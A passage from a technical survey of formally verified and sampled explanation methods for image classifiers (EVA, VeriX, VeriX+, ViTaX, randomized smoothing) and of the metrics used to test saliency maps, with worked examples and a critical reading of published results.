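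Increasing ε can change the ranking. Suppose that changing one pixel raises the margin by three times the change, up to a limit of 0.3, and changing another raises it by the same amount as the change, without a limit. At ε = 0.1, the first pixel scores 0.3 and the second 0.1. At ε = 0.5, the first still scores 0.3, but the second scores 0.5. A map is therefore incomplete without its ε, and computing it at several values of ε shows which cells stay near the top.

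The value of 0.5 for digits is very large if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Every pixel is then within 0.5 of mid-grey, so the set around each digit contains the same uniform grey image. For every digit that the network classifies differently from this grey image, some change in the set must alter the decision, so $\overline A(B)$ can't be negative. EVA can still compare cells for these digits, but it can't certify the decision. The value of 5 for ImageNet is probably on a scale of 0 to 255, where it is a change of about 2%.

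The set, as Fel and colleagues define it, also includes values that no image can have. For example, a black pixel with a value of 0 may fall to −0.5. The bound still holds for all real images, but an impossible image may determine the score. Decomon's box functions accept separate limits for each pixel, so a user can restrict every range to values between black and white.

Even an exact search of the set does not cover images outside it, and hiding a region usually produces such an image. With ε = 0.5, a white pixel can darken to 0.5 but not to black. If the network responds only when that pixel falls below 0.3, EVA gives the pixel a score of zero, although covering it with black could change the decision. Conversely, a network may be so sensitive to the difference between two neighbouring pixels that small opposite changes alter the decision, even though covering both with one colour has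 no effect.

EVA can measure the effect of hiding regions only if the perturbation space includes images with hidden regions, as it does with the mask layer from the previous section. EVA's formula then applies unchanged, with $B_i$ containing the masks that leave cell i visible. The worst-case scores for the dog image in the first section are exact scores of this kind. Fel and colleagues tested EVA only on sets of small pixel changes. A version for masks would again depend on a baseline value, and it would still need to bound the margin directly to avoid the separate-class artefact.

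### Work since EVA

EVA appears to have no independent tests from 2024 to 2026, and no direct successor that scores cells by the drop in a verified bound. The most similar method is VeriSHAP, which bounds each cell's Shapley value directly, so its guarantee applies to the numbers on the map.

Decomon is still in use. A tutorial by ANITI (2026), an AI institute in Toulouse, applies it to robustness against sensor noise and misclassification. The tutorial also covers certified training, which uses bounds while a network learns and tends to make the trained network's bounds tighter. Tighter bounds could make EVA's scores more accurate, but certified training produces a new network, so it doesn't help explain an existing one.

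Fel became more sceptical of saliency maps. His thesis presents EVA as the first attribution method with formal guarantees, then reports that attribution methods did little to help real users in complex cases, though they were good enough to reveal biases in simpler ones. He doesn't single out EVA in that summary, but the finding still matters for it because a guarantee about the network's output does not make a map easier to interpret.

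Other researchers use bounds to find sets of pixels instead of computing scores. Boumazouza (2025) describes a method that frees a batch of pixels at once and uses a single bound computation to check that the decision still holds. Ordinary saliency maps also help in choosing which pixels to free first.

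## Certifying a set of pixels instead of scoring each one

A sufficient pixel set is a group of pixels that, held at their original values, keep the decision unchanged whatever the other pixels do within a stated range. Boumazouza's method looks for sets of this kind. If each of the other pixels may change by up to ε, a set S is sufficient for the image x when

$$\arg\max_c f_c(x+\delta)=\arg\max_c f_c(x)\quad\text{whenever } |\delta_i|\le\varepsilon \text{ for every } i,\ \text{and } \delta_i=0 \text{ for } i\in S.$$

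A verifier can prove that S is sufficient by showing that a single upper bound on the margin, with S held, is below zero. Slack in the bounds can distort EVA's scores, because EVA subtracts one bound from another. In this test, slack can make a sufficient set fail, but it can never make an insufficient set pass. EVA's calculations already include this test for single cells, since cell i alone is a sufficient set if holding it brings the bound on the margin below zero.

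The whole image is always sufficient because it leaves no pixels to change, so only small sets are informative. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any one of its pixels makes it insufficient. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, showed how to find minimal sets for neural networks. Abduction here means working back from a result to facts that guarantee it. Their definition lets inputs outside the set take any value, whereas the later methods below limit them to a range of ε.

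The basic procedure starts with every pixel held fixed and goes through them one at a time. For each pixel, a verifier checks whether the decision could change if that pixel varied along with all those already released. If it could, the pixel stays in the set. Otherwise, the procedure releases it. One pass is enough because later releases only add to the possible changes, so a pixel that had to stay when it was first tested would have to stay if tested again.

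In the two-pixel network with changes of up to 2, letting $x_1$ vary allows a margin of 0.5, so an exact verifier keeps it in the set. Letting $x_2$ vary leaves the margin at −1.5, so the verifier excludes $x_2$ and the set is $x_1$ alone. A verifier that bounds each class separately also keeps $x_1$, but its upper bound on the margin is 6.5 when only $x_2$ varies, so it keeps $x_2$ too. The resulting sufficient set is valid but useless because it contains the whole image.

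With changes of up to 1, no allowed change alters the decision, so the exact minimal set is empty. Separate bounds can prove that $x_1$ is safe to release but not that $x_2$ is, so the set they give is $x_2$ alone. That set is also valid, even though $x_2$ is the one pixel that has no effect on the decision. Being in a certified set is therefore evidence of importance only if the verifier is complete. For each pixel it keeps, a complete verifier can produce an actual image in which changing that pixel, along with the released ones, alters the decision.

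### Minimal sets and smallest sets

An image can have several minimal sets. In the two-class dog image, the head alone is sufficient, because no mask can change the decision while the head stays visible. The body and the grass are also sufficient together, because the score for "dog" never falls below 0.70 while both stay visible. Neither is enough by itself, so they form another minimal set, which has no cell in common with the first.

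The minimal set that the procedure finds depends on the order in which it tries to release the cells. If it tries the head first, it releases the head and is left with the body and grass, but if it tries the head last, it is left with the head. A cell outside a minimal set may therefore matter as much as the cells inside it. Some papers on these methods call the released pixels "irrelevant", which is true only while the other pixels stay fixed.

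The smallest sufficient set is harder to find. Ignatiev and colleagues' algorithm collects counterexamples, which are altered images that change the model's decision. For each counterexample, a sufficient set must include at least one of the altered pixels. The algorithm picks the smallest set that meets this condition for all the counterexamples so far and checks whether it is sufficient. If it isn't, the algorithm adds a new counterexample and repeats.

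For the dog image, it might start with the picture showing only the grass, which scores 0.10. The set must then include the head or the body. If it tries the body, the picture showing only the body scores 0.40 and is a counterexample, so the set must also include the head or the grass. The head alone meets both conditions and passes the test.

Finding the smallest set can take a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and the result is often only slightly smaller than a minimal set. On tabular medical data, minimal sets averaged 5.15 of 9 features for breast cancer and 11.42 of 19 for hepatitis, compared with 4.86 and 9.39 for the smallest sets. On images of handwritten digits, the algorithm did not find any smallest sets within an hour.

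Finding a minimal set for a digit took 53 seconds on average, for networks with one hidden layer of 15 or 20 units that only had to tell two digits apart. The sets were large, averaging 64% of the 784 pixels. When the procedure worked from the top left corner to the bottom right, it released the top of the digit and kept the bottom, because by the time it reached the bottom it had used up most of the changes that the decision could tolerate. Releasing the outer pixels first, or the dark ones, gave different but equally valid sets for the same digit and network.

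### Choosing the order

*VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) limits each pixel to a range of ε and tries to release the least sensitive pixels first. To find the order, it alters one pixel at a time and measures the drop in the class score, which is occlusion with single pixels. On digits, where a black fill would leave the background unchanged, it reverses each pixel's brightness instead.

On digits with ε at 5% of the brightness range, the average set had 181 pixels in this order and 294 in random order. On traffic signs with ε at 0.5%, the difference was smaller, with 357 pixels in this order and 384 in random order. If a saliency map ranks the pixels badly, the set gets larger, but the guarantee still holds.

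In the same experiments, Wu and colleagues replaced their complete verifier with DeepPoly, a looser one that computes linear bounds without splitting any ReLUs. The average set for digits grew from 181 to 331 pixels, while the time fell from 175 to 106 seconds. For traffic signs, the set grew only from 357 to 385 pixels, which they attribute to the smaller ε. Bounds are tighter over a narrow range, so a complete search had less room to improve the result.

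Repeating the VeriX procedure for several values of ε can also produce a graded map. For one handwritten zero, changing every pixel at once by up to 1% did not alter the network's prediction, so the set was empty. As ε increased, fewer pixels could be left out of the set, and colouring each pixel by the largest ε at which it could be left out made the outline of the zero visible.

### Fewer checks and smaller sets

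Checking the pixels one at a time means solving a verification problem for each pixel, and each problem may take minutes. A successor, VeriX+, reduces both the number of checks and the size of the sets. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes four changes.

VeriX+ orders the pixels by using bounds instead of single altered images. For each pixel, it computes a lower bound on the predicted class's score when only that pixel varies within ε, and it tries the pixels with the highest bounds first. In the two-pixel network with ε = 2, the bounds are 7.5 for $x_1$ and 3.5 for $x_2$, so VeriX+ would try $x_1$ first, as though it mattered less. This doesn't affect the result, because both orders lead to the same set.

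A binary search saves most of the running time when most pixels can be released. It tries to release half of the pixels in one check and splits that half further only if the check fails. Because it keeps the original pixel order, it returns the same set as the one-by-one procedure. For a 784-pixel digit, the search takes only 2 checks if the network is robust to changes in every pixel, but 1,295 if no pixel can be released.

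Each check must also rule out every other class. VeriX+ starts with the highest-scoring one, because it is the most likely to outscore the predicted class and a single failure ends the check. On a convolutional network for traffic signs, this alone cut the average time from 1,898 to 1,313 seconds.

The fourth change is an alternative to the binary search, adapted from an older algorithm called QuickXplain. If it cannot release one half of the pixels, it tries the other half before splitting either, which changes the order as it runs. With VeriX's original order, this reduced the average set for the same network from 569 to 506 pixels. With the order from bounds, it reduced the average by less than one pixel and took about 30% longer than the binary search.

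The table compares VeriX with VeriX+, using the order from bounds and the binary search. The figures are averages over the first 100 test images, excluding those for which the empty set was sufficient.

| Network | Pixels | ε | VeriX: set size, time | VeriX+: set size, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 784 | 5% | 187, 92 s | 180, 28 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 784 | 5% | 106, 439 s | 101, 42 s |
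| Traffic signs, fully connected | 1,024 | 1% | 529, 615 s | 334, 150 s |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 1,024 | 1% | 569, 1,898 s | 356, 251 s |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 1,024 | 1% | 589, 438 s | 466, 239 s |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 1,024 | 1% | 665, 1,617 s | 554, 371 s |

These networks are tiny. According to the extended version of the paper, *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024), the fully connected ones have two hidden layers of 10 units each. The convolutional ones have two convolutional layers with four channels, followed by a layer of 20 units. The traffic-sign networks distinguish only the ten most common signs.

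The ranges are also narrow, since a 1% change is only about two and a half of the 255 brightness steps. Guaranteeing the convolutional network's CIFAR-10 decision against changes that small requires holding more than half of the image fixed. Such a set is more useful for showing how fragile the network is than for showing which pixels support the decision. The guarantee also doesn't cover hiding the rest of the image.

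The size of the set may help identify wrong predictions and unfamiliar inputs. For a fully connected digit network, the set averaged 177 pixels when the network was right and 399 when it was wrong. When Wu and colleagues fed traffic signs to a digit network, a randomly chosen sign had a larger set than a randomly chosen digit about 98% of the time. For CIFAR-10 images, the figure was 93%.

VeriX+ also worked on a small transformer that steers an aircraft along a taxiway from camera images, producing sets of 91 pixels in about six minutes. The researchers say it does not yet scale to large current models.

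### Verifying a smaller network first

Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, reduce the computation each check needs by shrinking the network. Their method merges hidden units that behave alike over the allowed range of images and uses intervals to account for the error. For any input, the merged network therefore outputs a range for each class that is certain to contain the original network's score, so any set of pixels that is sufficient for the merged network is also sufficient for the original.

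The converse does not hold. The paper's worked example uses a network with three inputs and three hidden units, and tests whether holding the third input fixed is enough to guarantee the prediction. With all three hidden units merged into one, the predicted class scores between 17 and 59 and the rival class between 4 and 28. These ranges overlap, so the test fails. With only two units merged, the ranges are 37 to 55 and 8 to 22. The predicted class always wins, so the procedure can release the other two inputs without analysing the full network.

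When a test fails, the method takes an image that changes the merged network's decision and runs it through the original network. If the image changes the original network's decision too, the pixel under test must stay in the set. If it doesn't, the failure came from the merging, so the method splits some of the merged units and repeats the test. This technique, called abstraction refinement, is common in software verification.

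| Images | Time on the full network | Time with merging | Time limit | Set size at the limit, full network | Set size at the limit, merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 208 s | 122 s | 100 s | 409 | 204 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,838 s | 1,181 s | 1,000 s | 449 | 308 |
| Traffic signs | 23,504 s | 10,235 s | 10,000 s | 502 | 231 |

The time limits affect how large the set is. The procedure starts with all pixels held fixed and releases one only after a successful proof, so it can stop at any moment and still return a valid set, but stopping early leaves that set larger than necessary.

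Bassan and colleagues also prove that the finished set is minimal, provided the last check, on the full network, ends in either a proof or a real counterexample. In their worked example, the test compares the predicted class's lowest score with each rival's highest. For the two-pixel network with changes of up to 1, that comparison produces neither a proof nor a counterexample for $x_2$, because the bound on the margin stays above zero and no counterexample exists. The guarantee of minimality, unlike that of sufficiency, therefore depends on having a complete verifier at the end.

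### Certifying against one rival class

Mistaking a stop sign for a 60 km/h limit is more dangerous than mistaking it for a no-passing sign. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026) introduces ViTaX, which lets the user name the dangerous class and considers only that alternative.

It uses the gradient to rank the pixels by how strongly each affects the rival's score. It then finds how many pixels, counting from the top of the ranking, can all change by up to ε without the rival winning, while the rest of the image stays fixed. A binary search finds this number in about 10 checks for a 784-pixel digit. In a 16-pixel example, the search tests the top 16, 8, 4, 6 and 5 pixels and settles on 5.

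ViTaX returns the pixels that are free to change, whereas VeriX returns the pixels it holds fixed. ViTaX therefore certifies the part of the image it does not highlight as sufficient against the one rival class. An experiment in the ViTaX paper confirms that the highlighted pixels are not a sufficient set. When the researchers kept only those pixels of a traffic sign and filled in the rest from images of the rival class, the network switched to the rival class in 30% of trials.

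A longer list is therefore a stronger guarantee, because it covers more possible changes. Yet Wang and colleagues treat shorter lists as better and compare their length with the size of VeriX's sets. In their test on digits, ViTaX returned 121 pixels, which it proved could vary without one particular rival winning. VeriX returned 472, but these are the pixels left over after it proved that about 312 others could vary without any of the nine rivals winning. Neither guarantee contains the other, because ViTaX covers the sensitive pixels and VeriX starts from the insensitive ones. ViTaX took 12 seconds, compared with 700 for VeriX.

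The direction also matters for judging verifiers. On a small digit-recognition network, ViTaX's lists averaged 130 pixels with an exact verifier and 111 with a faster, approximate one. Wang and colleagues suggest that the approximation may lead to a smaller, more critical set. A simpler explanation is that an approximate verifier can prove less, which makes ViTaX's lists too short and VeriX's sets too large.

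They also write that an empty list arises only when the model is not robust. The two-pixel network is a counterexample. With ε = 2, the rival's score responds most to $x_2$, so ViTaX would rank it first. Their test requires the predicted class's lowest score to exceed the rival's highest. When $x_2$ alone varies, those scores are 3.5 and 10, so the test fails and the list is empty. But no change to $x_2$ can alter the decision, so an exact test of the margin would list it.

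For larger networks, ViTaX uses the CP-Star solver, which took 55 to 67 seconds per image on networks with 11,000 to 694,000 parameters. That is surprisingly little variation for a method that analyses weights. If "CP" stands for conformal prediction, which derives its guarantees from samples, these results hold with high probability rather than with certainty.

On the small digit network, CP-Star's lists averaged 130.3 pixels and the exact verifier's averaged 129.7. No sound method can certify a longer list than the exact verifier does, so if both averages cover the same images, CP-Star accepted at least one list that it should have rejected.

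### Guarantees that hold with stated confidence

Sampling can support a weaker claim about a model of any size. One can keep a set of pixels fixed, change the others at random N times, and count how often the model's decision changes. If the decision never changes, then with 95% confidence, fewer than about 3/N of such random changes would alter it. For N = 3,000, that bound is 0.1%. The result applies to the original model, and the test does not need the model's weights.

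It doesn't cover the worst case, and the difference is large in practice. Anchors, a method by the developers of LIME, uses sampling to look for sets of pixels that keep the decision with high probability. Bassan and colleagues checked these sets for 100 images per dataset and found that only 25% for digits, 17% for traffic signs and 3% for CIFAR-10 were sufficient everywhere in the range they considered. SIS, another sampling method, did worse on all three datasets.

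In an earlier test, Wu and colleagues replaced the background of each anchor with other images up to 1,000 times. Only 37 of 100 digits and 15 of 100 traffic signs kept their class every time. The same table lists 100% for VeriX, but that figure is for changes within ε, which are much smaller than replacing the background.

Randomized smoothing turns a statement about random changes into one about every small change, by replacing the model with a smoothed version. As *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) explains, the smoothed model g returns the class that the original model f predicts most often when one adds random noise η to the image:

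$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\ \mathbb{P}\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big),\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

Moving the image by much less than the typical size of the noise hardly changes which noisy images are likely, so no class can gain or lose much probability. If the top class has a probability of at least $p_A$ and the runner-up at most $p_B$, the decision of g stays the same for every change with a Euclidean length below

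$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function.

Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.25, and the classifier assigns all 1,000 noisy copies to the same class. Then, with 99.9% confidence, $p_A$ is at least 0.993 and R is about 0.61. Using 100,000 copies raises R only to about 0.95. A radius of 0.61 covers changing one greyscale pixel by more than half its range. If the change is spread evenly over the 150,528 colour values of an ImageNet image, each value can change by less than half a brightness step.

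*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* applies the same idea to the saliency map. It treats the map as a segmentation, with each pixel labeled, for example, as important or unimportant. The certificate means that a pixel's label in the smoothed map stays the same for every change to the image up to the radius. The certificate does not apply to the ordinary map, and a stable label is not necessarily correct.

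The calculation needs many maps. To have 95% confidence in all 50,176 pixels of a 224 by 224 image at once, the chance of error for each pixel must be about one in a million. At that level, if a pixel gets the same label in 90% of 1,000 noisy copies, the true share is at least 82%, which gives a radius of 0.23 at σ = 0.25. The same 1,000 maps can be used for every pixel, but making them with RISE at 8,000 masks per map takes 8 million runs of the model.

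Gaussian noise suits small changes to pixel values. For hidden cells, the natural noise is to hide more cells at random, which is the idea behind the multiplicative smoothing of Xue and colleagues (2023). The reason it works is simple. Let the smoothed score of a mask S be the average score after each visible cell survives with probability q. Revealing or hiding one more cell makes no difference whenever the noise would have hidden that cell anyway. If scores lie between 0 and 1, one cell can therefore change the smoothed score of any class by at most q. If the top class leads by γ, its lead survives any r changes to the mask as long as

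$$r<\frac{\gamma}{2q}.$$

With q = 1/8 and a lead of 0.6, this guarantee holds if any two cells are revealed or hidden, however much that changes the pixels. It does not cover even one cell when q = 1/2, whatever the lead. So the model must recognise the object from an eighth of the visible cells, which most classifiers never learned to do. Estimating the lead over one rival to within 0.05 with 95% confidence takes about 2,400 runs per mask.

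### Sufficiency, stability and ranking

These certificates rule out different things.

| Result | What the certificate rules out | What it describes | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient set (VeriX, VeriX+, merging) | Changes to the other pixels within ε alter the decision | Original model | Proof |
| ViTaX list, with a sound verifier | Changes to the listed pixels within ε let the chosen rival win | Original model | Proof |
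| Random test of a set | More than 3/N of random changes to the other pixels alter the decision | Original model | 95% confidence |
| Smoothed map | Changes to the image up to R alter a pixel's label | Smoothed map | Stated confidence |
| Smoothing over masks | Revealing or hiding r cells alters the decision | Smoothed model | Stated confidence |
| VeriSHAP bounds | A cell's Shapley value lies outside its interval | Original model | Proof |

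A stable map may be worthless. A method that highlights the centre of every image without running the model would pass any stability test at any radius, because its map never changes.

The pixels in a sufficient set are not ranked, and pixels outside the set can score higher than those inside it. For example, one of the two minimal sets for the dog image contains the body and grass but not the head, which has the highest Shapley value.

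Exact scores do not guarantee a sufficient set of pixels either. In the earlier example with a margin of $\max(x_1,x_2)-1$, both pixels have exact worst-case scores of zero, but the only sufficient set contains both, because changing either one alone can change the decision. The procedure that releases one pixel at a time finds this set because it tests each pixel while the other is still held fixed.

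Certifying a ranking requires bounds on the scores that are tight enough that the intervals do not overlap. VeriSHAP can provide such bounds for small networks, but EVA does not.

A certificate of sufficiency is easier to add to an existing map. One can fix the n highest-ranked pixels of any saliency map and use a verifier to check whether changing the rest can alter the decision. If n pixels are enough, so are n + 1, so a binary search finds the smallest n in about 10 checks for a 784-pixel digit. This set is usually not minimal, since it may include pixels that could be left free without losing the guarantee. But a poor map needs a larger n than a good one for the same guarantee, so n can be used to compare maps.

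## Testing whether the maps are right

The smallest n that a verifier can certify is a strict test of a map, but only for networks small enough to verify. For larger networks, researchers use metrics that alter parts of the image in the order the map ranks them and record how the model's output changes. These metrics are also perturbation methods, so they share many of the maps' weaknesses.

### Four common metrics

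Deletion hides the cells one after another, starting with the most important, and tracks the score. If $T_j$ is the set of the j highest-ranked cells, the result is the area under the curve,

$$\text{Deletion}=\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{u(D\setminus T_{j-1})+u(D\setminus T_j)}{2}.$$

A small area means the score fell early. Insertion starts with everything hidden and restores the cells in the same order, so $u(T_j)$ replaces $u(D\setminus T_j)$ and a large area is better. Petsiuk and colleagues proposed both metrics in the RISE paper.

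µFidelity comes from Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*. It hides random sets T of a fixed size m and correlates each set's total importance with the drop in the score:

$$\mu F=\operatorname{Corr}_{|T|=m}\Big(\sum_{i\in T}a_i,\ \ u(D)-u(D\setminus T)\Big).$$

Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate may be inaccurate because they try only some of the possible sets. The metric therefore has a sampling error of its own.

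All three metrics need a baseline value. If the map and the metric both use black, both will miss a black dog, and the metric will seem to confirm the map.

Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis*, designed Robustness-S_r to avoid this. The test, which also appears in EVA's first theorem, uses the distance

$$\varepsilon^*(T)=\min_\delta\{\|\delta\| : \text{the decision changes, and } \delta_i=0 \text{ for } i\notin T\},$$

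averaged as T grows to include more of the highest-ranked pixels. Lower is better. Since the exact distance is intractable for modern networks, they search for it with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeatedly follows the gradient towards a wrong answer. Any adversarial image it finds gives an upper limit on the distance, but a closer one may exist. There may also be no distance to find. In the two-pixel network, no change to $x_2$ alone alters the decision, so a tester would have to make up a number for any map that ranks $x_2$ first.

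The metrics can disagree even without sampling error. This table applies three of them to the maps of the three-cell dog image.

| Map | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | µFidelity, one cell hidden | µFidelity, two cells hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.483 | 0.450 | 1.00 | −0.60 |
| RISE or Shapley | 0.417 | 0.550 | −0.24 | 0.92 |
| LIME | 0.517 | 0.617 | 0.61 | 0.27 |

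Every map ranks first in at least one column. LIME ranks last on deletion but first on insertion, and occlusion falls from first to last on µFidelity when two cells are hidden instead of one.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that such reversals occur between three published criteria. They sort eight criteria into three groups, according to whether the importance values should predict changes in the score, whether disturbing the top features should move the score, or whether the top features alone should keep it high. The µFidelity formula belongs to the first group, a close relative of deletion to the second, and insertion to the third. They argue that the choice of metric has to be justified by how the explanation will be used. For example, deletion suits someone asking which features a network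 needs, while insertion suits someone asking whether a tumour alone is enough for the diagnosis.

### Maps that match their metric

Occlusion's perfect 1.00 in the table is guaranteed, because with one cell hidden, µFidelity compares the map with the same score drops that define occlusion.

Shanklin and colleagues found a less obvious case in a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo developed to select the reasons a lender gives a rejected applicant. The procedure picks the factors with the largest Shapley values. This choice always maximises a variant of the µFidelity correlation that weights the hidden sets as Shapley values do, so an auditor using that metric would approve the selected reasons whatever the model.

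Greedy-AS, the method that Hsieh and colleagues propose along with Robustness-S_r, is a clearer example. It builds a set of important pixels in steps. At each step, it tries random subsets of the remaining pixels, measures the distance to the nearest adversarial image when only the subset and the pixels already chosen may change, and fits an equally weighted regression to the distances. It then adds the pixels with the best coefficients to the set and repeats. The first step is therefore wide-kernel LIME with a distance in place of the score. Measuring each distance requires an adversarial attack, and Fel and colleagues put the total at more than 50,000 attacks per map.

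In the tests by Hsieh and colleagues, Greedy-AS had the best Robustness-S_r on handwritten digits, where lower scores are better. It scored 82.8, compared with 91.1 for the next best method and 193.8 for a random ranking. On ImageNet, it scored 44.0 and a plain gradient map scored 45.5. Occlusion (58.5) and SHAP (60.0) did worse there than a random ranking (56.1). The researchers say the result for Greedy-AS is unsurprising because they designed the method for this metric.

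A method also gains an advantage when the metric uses the same attack it does. If PGD fails to find a nearby adversarial image for some set of pixels, Greedy-AS treats those pixels as unimportant, and a metric that also runs PGD will usually miss the same image. A different attack might find it and expose the mistake. Fel and colleagues use this overlap to explain why Greedy-AS beats EVA on Robustness-S_r. Their explanation is plausible, but they did not rerun the metric with another attack.

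Similarly, a saliency method can score better when its baseline value is close to the fill value used in the test. Hsieh and colleagues computed SHAP and integrated gradients with a baseline of zero, then ran insertion and deletion tests with several fills. Both methods did much better when the fill was close to zero than when it was bright or random. Scores for expected gradients, which averages over many baselines, varied much less across fills.

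Some newer methods optimise the metrics directly. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) optimises the insertion area minus the deletion area, and *Learn to Rank* (2026) trains a model to produce the ranking. A good score on those metrics mainly shows that the optimisation worked. Both papers evaluate with more than one fill, which makes it harder for a method to benefit from the quirks of a single fill.

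### EVA's results in 2023

Fel and colleagues compared EVA with ten other methods on three networks. The digit classifier has five dense layers and is over 98% accurate. The CIFAR-10 classifier has three convolutional and two dense layers and is 75% accurate. For ImageNet, they used VGG16 and the hybrid version of EVA, which has no guarantee. They averaged each score over 500 images and filled hidden pixels with random values. Grad-CAM++, one of the methods in the table, combines the feature maps of a late convolutional layer, using gradients as weights, so it does not apply to the dense digit network.

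| Images and method | Deletion ↓ | Insertion ↑ | µFidelity ↑ | Robustness-S_r ↓ | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits: EVA | 0.089 | 0.736 | 0.428 | 0.069 | 1.29 |
| Digits: RISE | 0.248 | 0.558 | 0.133 | 0.093 | 2.26 |
| Digits: Greedy-AS | 0.260 | 0.497 | 0.110 | 0.061 | 335 |
| Digits: plain gradient | 0.193 | 0.633 | 0.378 | 0.071 | 0.04 |
| CIFAR-10: EVA | 0.164 | 0.290 | 0.352 | 0.025 | 12.7 |
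| CIFAR-10: RISE | 0.196 | 0.273 | 0.157 | 0.385 | 20.5 |
| CIFAR-10: Grad-CAM++ | 0.270 | 0.326 | 0.102 | 0.094 | 0.39 |
| CIFAR-10: Greedy-AS | 0.205 | 0.264 | −0.003 | 0.013 | 4,618 |
| CIFAR-10: plain gradient | 0.171 | 0.172 | −0.021 | 0.026 | 0.16 |
| ImageNet: EVA hybrid | 0.070 | 0.289 | 0.048 | 0.758 | 6,454 |
| ImageNet: RISE | 0.074 | 0.276 | 0.154 | 0.818 | 1,215 |
| ImageNet: Grad-CAM++ | 0.074 | 0.285 | 0.054 | 0.800 | 0.19 |
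| ImageNet: Greedy-AS | 0.088 | 0.047 | 0.023 | 0.612 | 18,005 |
| ImageNet: plain gradient | 0.057 | 0.126 | 0.035 | 0.769 | 0.36 |

The times are for 500 maps on the small datasets and 100 on ImageNet, according to the caption of the main results, but for 100 maps on all three according to the caption of the ablation table. The ablation table also lists Greedy-AS's ImageNet time as 180,056 seconds, while the main results list 18,005, so one of the two figures is probably a misprint.

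EVA's lead is largest on the digits, and part of that lead may come from the random greys that the metrics use to fill the background. Most of a digit image is black. Occlusion, RISE, integrated gradients and gradient-times-input all use black as their baseline value, so they can't detect importance in the background, whereas EVA's ε of 0.5 allows many of the same changes as the metrics. On deletion, the four methods with a black baseline score from 0.209 to 0.248, while the three gradient methods without a baseline score from 0.185 to 0.207. The fill can't explain all of the results, because Greedy-AS has no baseline either and does worst of all, and EVA is also far ahead of the three gradient methods without a baseline.

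Greedy-AS's last place on the digits is also odd, because it came first on deletion and insertion in the digit tests by Hsieh and colleagues, who also filled hidden pixels with random values. Their network was convolutional, and the settings may have differed. If a change of network or settings can move a method from first to last, results on one small digit classifier are weak evidence about other models.

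On CIFAR-10, EVA has the best scores on deletion and µFidelity. A plain gradient map takes about an eightieth of the time and comes within 0.007 of EVA on deletion and within 0.001 on Robustness-S_r, but EVA is clearly better on the other two metrics.

EVA's ImageNet results are weaker than the paper suggests. The text ranks EVA second on µFidelity, but the table puts it third, behind RISE and Grad-CAM++. On deletion, it is fifth of eleven. It comes first on insertion, but only by 0.004 over Grad-CAM++, which ran about 34,000 times as fast. RISE took less than a fifth of EVA's time. RISE also has the highest µFidelity, 0.154, which means that its maps account for only about 2% of the variation in the score drops, compared with about 0.2% for EVA's.

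SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of noisy copies of the image, has the best ImageNet deletion score, 0.051, but an insertion score of only 0.069. Hsieh and colleagues suspect that the deletion test favours scattered pixels that disrupt a network's output without being meaningful, and SmoothGrad's two scores are consistent with that.

The tables show no error ranges. If single-image scores had a standard deviation of 0.1, an average over 500 images would have a standard error of about 0.004, which is as large as EVA's lead on insertion. The methods ran on the same images, so paired differences would be more precise, but the paper doesn't report them.

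### What the bounds contributed

Fel and colleagues tested how much verification matters by keeping EVA's formula and changing only how they estimated the largest margin. The results for the digits follow.

| Estimate of the largest margin | Average bound | Deletion ↓ | Insertion ↑ | µFidelity ↑ | Robustness-S_r ↓ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | 4.58 | 0.148 | 0.588 | 0.222 | 0.077 |
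| Forward bounds | 2.66 | 0.150 | 0.580 | 0.209 | 0.078 |
| Backward bounds | 2.36 | 0.115 | 0.607 | 0.274 | 0.074 |
| All three combined | 1.55 | 0.089 | 0.736 | 0.428 | 0.069 |
| Random draws | n/a | 0.101 | 0.621 | 0.378 | 0.067 |

Tighter bounds give better maps, with one exception: forward bounds are tighter than interval bounds but score slightly worse on every metric. Switching from forward to backward bounds lowers the average bound by only 0.30 but clearly improves the map. Average tightness is therefore a poor predictor of map quality, at least for this one network.

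The last row is a bigger problem for the case for verification. Random sampling, which guarantees nothing, beats interval, forward and backward bounds on all four metrics. Only the combined bounds do better, and only on three of the four. Someone who can compute just one kind of bound might get a better map by sampling.

On CIFAR-10, random draws did slightly better on Robustness-S_r (0.022 against 0.025) and on µFidelity. Across both datasets, bounds won five of eight comparisons, so their speed is a more consistent benefit than their scores.

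Most of EVA's lead on deletion for the digits doesn't depend on verification. The best rival scores 0.185, the sampled version of EVA 0.101 and the verified version 0.089, so about seven eighths of the improvement remains without bounds. On insertion and µFidelity, however, the sampled version does no better than a plain gradient map, and EVA leads only with the combined bounds.

Another version, Greedy-AO, uses EVA's margin in the Greedy-AS procedure and still relies on attacks. On CIFAR-10, it had a slightly better deletion score than EVA (0.162) but a µFidelity of only 0.041. Because it also builds up its set of pixels step by step, comparing it with EVA doesn't isolate the effect of the bounds. A more direct comparison would keep EVA's formula and estimate both margins with a strong attack, which searches far better than random draws. The published ablations don't include this comparison.

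### Tests with known answers

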